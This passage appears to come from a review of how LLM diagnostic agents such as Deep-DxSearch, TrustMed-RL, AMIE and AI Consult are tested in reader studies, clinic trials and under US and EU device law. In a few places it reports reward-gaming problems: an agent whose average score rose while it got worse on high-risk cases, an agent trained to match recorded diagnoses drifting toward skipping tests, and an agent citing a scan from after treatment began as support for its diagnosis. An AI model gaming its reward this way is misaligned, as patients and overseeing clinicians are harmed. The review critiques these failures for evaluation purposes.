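Silent running avoids a flaw in testing on past cases, whose records may include information from after the doctors reached a diagnosis. Zhan and colleagues publish a run in which TrustMed-RL correctly diagnoses sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in a 27-year-old man with a lump in his testicle. One of the scan reports it received came from four months after the man had started high-dose steroids and showed that his swollen lymph nodes had shrunk. The agent cited the shrinkage as support for sarcoidosis. But the man's doctors must already have had a working diagnosis when they chose that treatment, so a doctor diagnosing him for the first time would not have had that scan.

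During silent running, the agent sees only the patient information that exists at that hour. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) plan a similar test in Rwanda, using recordings of real consultations between community health workers and patients. Silent running is limited for an agent that orders tests, because nobody carries out its orders and it gets only the results that the doctors asked for.

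### Three physicians and 150 past cases

Zheng and colleagues carried out the first step with Deep-DxSearch. Three physicians, with six, eight and more than ten years of experience, diagnosed 150 past cases alone, with help from DeepSeek-R1, and with help from Deep-DxSearch. A hundred of the cases, half common diseases and half rare, came from the collections that supplied the training data. The other 50 were rare-disease cases from Xinhua Hospital, which supplied no training data.

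| Cases | Physicians alone | With DeepSeek-R1 | With Deep-DxSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 150 | 45.6% | 60.9% | 69.1% |
| 50 from Xinhua Hospital | 44.0% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| The other 100 (calculated from the rows above) | 46.3% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The gain was about as large on the Xinhua cases as on the others, which is encouraging.

The percentages for all cases correspond to 205, 274 and 311 correct answers out of 450, which suggests that each physician diagnosed each case three times, once in each condition. Zheng and colleagues randomised the order of assistance, but a doctor who sees the same unusual case three times may well remember the earlier advice. This could enlarge or shrink the differences between conditions, depending on the order.

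The agent's eight-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 would have a margin of error of about six points if all 450 answers were independent. But three doctors who read the same advice about the same patient will often be right or wrong together, which widens the margin, though a case-by-case comparison might narrow it again. The 23-point gain over working alone is far too large to be due to a lucky choice of cases. The study had only one physician at each level of experience, so it is harder to say whether other doctors would gain as much.

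The validation used 150 cases that the abstract calls "real-world". The records are real, but the doctors could not question or examine the patients, and their answers did not affect anyone's care. This is therefore weak evidence that the agent improves care in practice.

Zheng and colleagues don't describe how they scored the physicians. If they used the same strict word matching as for the models, a doctor could gain points just by copying the agent's wording. For example, a doctor who wrote "fatty liver" when working alone and its synonym "hepatic steatosis" after reading the agent's answer could count as having improved. Having independent physicians judge the answers without knowing which ones were written with the agent's help would remove this doubt, but not the doubt about debatable reference diagnoses.

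The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. Deep-DxSearch could search a large database of earlier patients, including patients from the same sources, while DeepSeek-R1 apparently relied on its own knowledge. Some or all of the eight-point lead may therefore come from the database. Testing a third assistant with the same tools as Deep-DxSearch but no reinforcement learning would have separated the effect of the training from that of the database.

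The physicians preferred Deep-DxSearch to DeepSeek-R1 on most qualities. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave it 4.2 for transparency of reasoning and 4.5 for clinical usefulness, compared with 3.3 and 3.2 for DeepSeek-R1. For time efficiency, Deep-DxSearch got only 2.0, while DeepSeek-R1 got 4.0. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low score to the time it takes to review the retrieved evidence. But their scoring guide defines a low score as a system response slower than 30 seconds, and the agent needs nearly 32 seconds per case, so the score seems to reflect the wait for the answer. The study doesn't report how long the doctors spent checking the answer, which matters more in a clinic with ten minutes per patient.

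### Physicians reading the reasoning

In a second exercise, three physicians rated each of the 942 steps in 110 Deep-DxSearch runs as factually wrong, redundant, valid or helpful. They rated 99.3% of the reasoning steps and 98.8% of the disease look-ups as valid or helpful. They rated only 34.9% of the reasoning steps and 46.3% of the look-ups as helpful, compared with 76.1% of the final diagnoses.

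When physicians rated whole runs, they judged only 66.7% to be free of hallucinations, meaning invented symptoms, results or medical facts. This is lower than the step ratings suggest. A run has between eight and nine steps, so if 1% of steps contained an error and errors fell at random, about 8% of runs would have one, rather than the third that physicians found. Some of the difference may come from small errors, such as overstating a symptom's severity, that kept a run from a perfect score without making any step invalid. The errors may also be concentrated in other kinds of step. Either way, the 99% figure is a poor guide to how often a doctor would find something false in the agent's account.

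Zheng and colleagues reduced the four-point scale to "good" and "bad", and report that the raters agreed with one another on 95% to 100% of positive ratings. Nearly every run counted as good on the reduced scale, so agreement would be high even by chance. If two raters each approved 97% of runs at random, their positive ratings would agree about 97% of the time.

Zhan and colleagues' two physicians rated whole runs of TrustMed-RL.

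| Quality | Runs rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | Runs rated 1 or 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct interpretation of the findings | 79.0% | 4.0% |
| Use of evidence and revision of the diagnosis | 72.0% | 5.5% |
| Grounding: the agent had really received the findings it cited | 83.0% | 6.0% |

All 200 runs had already passed the automatic judge, which rejects more than six in ten runs. The rejected runs are the most likely to contain invented findings or an early guess that the agent stuck to, so the 83% doesn't represent the agent's reasoning in general. A doctor using the agent on a new patient doesn't know whether the judge would pass or reject that run.

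In both exercises the reviewers could see the reference diagnosis. People who know the answer tend to find the reasoning that led to it more sensible than they otherwise would. Zhan and colleagues also didn't have reviewers rate runs from another model, so their ratings can't show whether reinforcement learning improved the reasoning. The same two physicians could rate a random mixture of accepted and rejected runs from two models, with the answers hidden, in no more time.

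### A hundred patients in Boston

The most thorough study of supervised use tested the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), Google's system for medical conversations. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

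A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk, became distressed or asked to end it, or if the advice might cause harm. No physician had to stop a conversation, but three times the physician added something: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, which would mean many stops in a busy clinic. The patients were also at relatively low risk, since clinic staff had already decided that they didn't need emergency care, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental-health complaints.

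Eight weeks later, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended their appointments. They settled on a final diagnosis for each patient. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or one "very close" to it, first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and anywhere in its list of up to seven in 90%.

This reference is better than a discharge label, because it draws on follow-up tests and specialists' notes. It still isn't fully independent of AMIE. The patient's doctor could read AMIE's list before making a diagnosis, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test ever confirmed what the doctor wrote. If AMIE suggested a viral infection, the doctor agreed and the patient recovered, the record would show that AMIE was right. AMIE's accuracy was in fact somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test. The simpler explanation is that those cases were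 easier, but the design can't rule out the other one. (About a quarter of the doctors who returned the survey hadn't had a chance to read the transcript. Comparing their patients with the rest might help, though there would be few of them.)

Blinded physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patients, while AMIE had only the chat. The results of this feasibility study support running a larger trial, but with 98 patients and no control group, the study can't show whether talking to AMIE improved patients' outcomes.

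Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) placed a supervised assistant for newborn care in two public health facilities in Kenya for another early-stage evaluation, described in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*.

### From fewer errors to the same outcomes in Kenya

The largest body of evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. A tool called AI Consult reads their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing but can ignore the advice.

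*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. The share of visits with a diagnostic error was 5.5 percentage points lower in that group, which implies a rate of about 29% rather than 35%. This is a big improvement if the notes reflect the care.

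Some of the measured improvement may reflect better note-taking rather than better care. AI Consult prompts officers to fill in missing details, and errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32%. An officer who always asked about fever but only now writes down the answer would appear to have improved. The results also depended on who rated the visits. When GPT-4.1 rated them, diagnostic errors fell by 19% and treatment errors by 22%. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, which comes from the same developer, so GPT-4.1 may give higher ratings to habits that the tool encourages, much as a judge used in training can. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

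*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at the same network. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
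| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but if the interval includes 1, the result doesn't show which group did better. The first row favours AI Consult after adjustment, even though the AI group's raw failure rate was slightly higher. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, which left the clinics unevenly represented. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. Adjusting for this imbalance is legitimate, but the apparent benefit then depends on the statistical model.

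The notes again improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Recorded diagnoses can improve without changing the rate of treatment failure, as happened here, because most patients in primary care recover whatever the doctor writes. Some of the improvement may also have been only on paper. The headline of the University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is fair about the decisions but omits that the trial's main outcome didn't improve. According to the same announcement, the findings may not carry over to richer countries, where care starts from a higher standard.

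The trial was too small to show whether the intervention reduces failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% with 80% power would take about 21,600 patients, and more after accounting for each officer seeing many patients. The trial's investigators estimate that detecting an effect on deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000.

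Some officers in the comparison group had probably also learned from the tool before the trial began, which would make it look less useful than it is. Penda's officers had used an earlier version since February 2024, and Korom and colleagues found that officers with AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts over time because they began to avoid the mistakes that caused them.

Experts found no link between AI Consult and any of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, six of which were deaths. This is reassuring about frequent harm, but it is little evidence against a harm that affects only one patient in 5,000.

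### Bad advice followed, good advice ignored

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed the sound on any other day and credits AI Consult, which was double-checking her work. This case illustrates the tool's purpose, but the tool can also lead an officer to abandon a correct plan.

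The average accuracy of assisted doctors doesn't show how many errors the agent corrected and how many it introduced. In the Deep-DxSearch study, the physicians gave 106 more correct answers with the agent than alone. The gain would be the same whether the agent corrected 106 errors and introduced none, or corrected 150 and introduced 44, but a hospital should judge these two outcomes very differently. Zheng and colleagues don't report separate results for cases where the agent's own advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

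*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest figures, from a review of the earlier version of AI Consult. Physicians examined 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had asked for the tool's full advice, and found the advice potentially harmful in 115 of them. The officers' final notes appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 of those visits and partly in 42, or 58% in total. The tool also removed a risk that was already in the officer's notes in 118 visits, only about a fifth of the visits that had one.

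By these counts, AI Consult removed more risks than it added, 118 against 67. But officers followed harmful advice more readily than helpful advice, which is worrying. Most of the harmful advice involved the wrong medicine or a missing possibility. In one case, the tool failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Reviewers judged 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations to be major concerns, but follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. The study reviewed past visits and had no comparison group, so some officers might have made the same mistakes without the tool.

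In the randomised trial, the more common problem was failing to act on good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 72% of the officers' decisions to follow or not follow the advice were unjustified. Because so few alerts were bad, most of these unjustified decisions must have been failures to act on good alerts. A more accurate model would do little for patients whose officer dismisses the alert.

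Neither study could compare an officer's decision after correct advice with the same officer's decision after incorrect advice. Deliberately giving wrong advice would be unethical in live care but is easy with past cases, so the first step can answer this question better than a trial. Developers could take cases that the agent gets wrong, show its reasoning to half of the doctors, and count how many abandon a correct diagnosis. This test seems especially worthwhile for an agent rewarded for finding supporting evidence, because its mistakes may come with convincing references.

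### No trial yet of an agent trained on diagnosis rewards

None of the systems that have reached patients in these studies learned from a reward for matching a recorded diagnosis.

| System | How developers prepared it | Furthest step | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep-DxSearch (Zheng and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning with a diagnosis-matching reward | Past cases, three physicians | 69.1% correct, 45.6% alone |
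| TrustMed-RL (Zhan and colleagues) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a diagnosis-matching reward | Physicians read past runs | 83% of accepted runs well grounded |
| AMIE (Brodeur and colleagues) | Prompts for Gemini 2.5, no medical fine-tuning | Supervised use, 100 patients | No safety stops |
| AI Consult (Agweyu and colleagues) | Prompts for GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | Randomised trial, 9,691 patients | No significant change in treatment failure |

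No agent trained in that way appears to have reached any prospective trial. The results for AMIE and AI Consult can't simply replace such a trial, because both are general models following instructions, and neither was trained in a way that pushed it towards one hospital's labels or towards skipping tests. A trained agent could be more accurate and still make kinds of mistakes that could not have appeared in these studies.

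Physicians' ratings of notes, an automatic judge's ratings and patients' health gave three different impressions of the same tool, so a trial of a diagnostic agent would be wise to fix its main outcome in advance and to check diagnoses against something the agent can't influence. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to do this, at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after advice from a language model, which provided an unassisted and an assisted plan for the same patient. Physicians at the clinic, who also examined and treated these patients, assessed both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check that didn't depend on what anyone wrote.

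### What American and European law require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless an exemption applies. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts decision support that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't process or analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
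- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

TrustMed-RL would fail the first condition because it analyzes scans, and AMIE would fail the third because it talks to patients. Deep-DxSearch is a plausible candidate for exemption because it works on text, suggests up to five diseases and shows its sources. Its exemption would then depend mostly on the fourth condition. A list of sources meets that condition only if a doctor has the time and knowledge to check them, so an agent for emergencies would have trouble meeting it.

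An exempt product needs no FDA review, so its maker doesn't have to show the agency a trial, a reader study or even a test score. If the software counts as a device, the maker must show that it is substantially equivalent to a similar product already on sale or, if it is a new type, provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Neither standard automatically requires a randomised trial.

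The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no comparable exemption for software that shows its reasoning. Software that informs diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An agent that might miss an ectopic pregnancy arguably belongs in class III. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date after sale, and for class III this normally includes a clinical investigation with patients.

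The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for medical devices that need outside assessment, although these don't apply yet. Providers will have to declare the system's accuracy and design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

#### Retraining with a different reward

Suppose a developer discovers that the reward gives too much credit for finding similar patients, halves the weight on that term and retrains the agent. The new policy may order different tests and miss different diseases, even though the agent's name, interface and intended use are the same.

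None of these laws has specific rules for the reward function, so the general rules on changes apply. In the United States, a change to a cleared device needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under Section 515C of the same act, the developer can instead make changes covered by a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has approved. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and what risks they bring. A plan to retrain on new cases from the same hospitals wouldn't obviously cover a new reward. The developer would need to have foreseen that change and described it in the plan.

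European rules are similar. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the assessing body must approve changes that could affect the safety or performance of an approved high-risk device. The Artificial Intelligence Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the system keeps learning after sale and the provider specified the changes at the first assessment.

In both places, then, a lot depends on whether the developer can show that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one. Average accuracy would be weak evidence of this, since Murphy and Saenz's agent improved its average score while getting worse at the high-risk cases.
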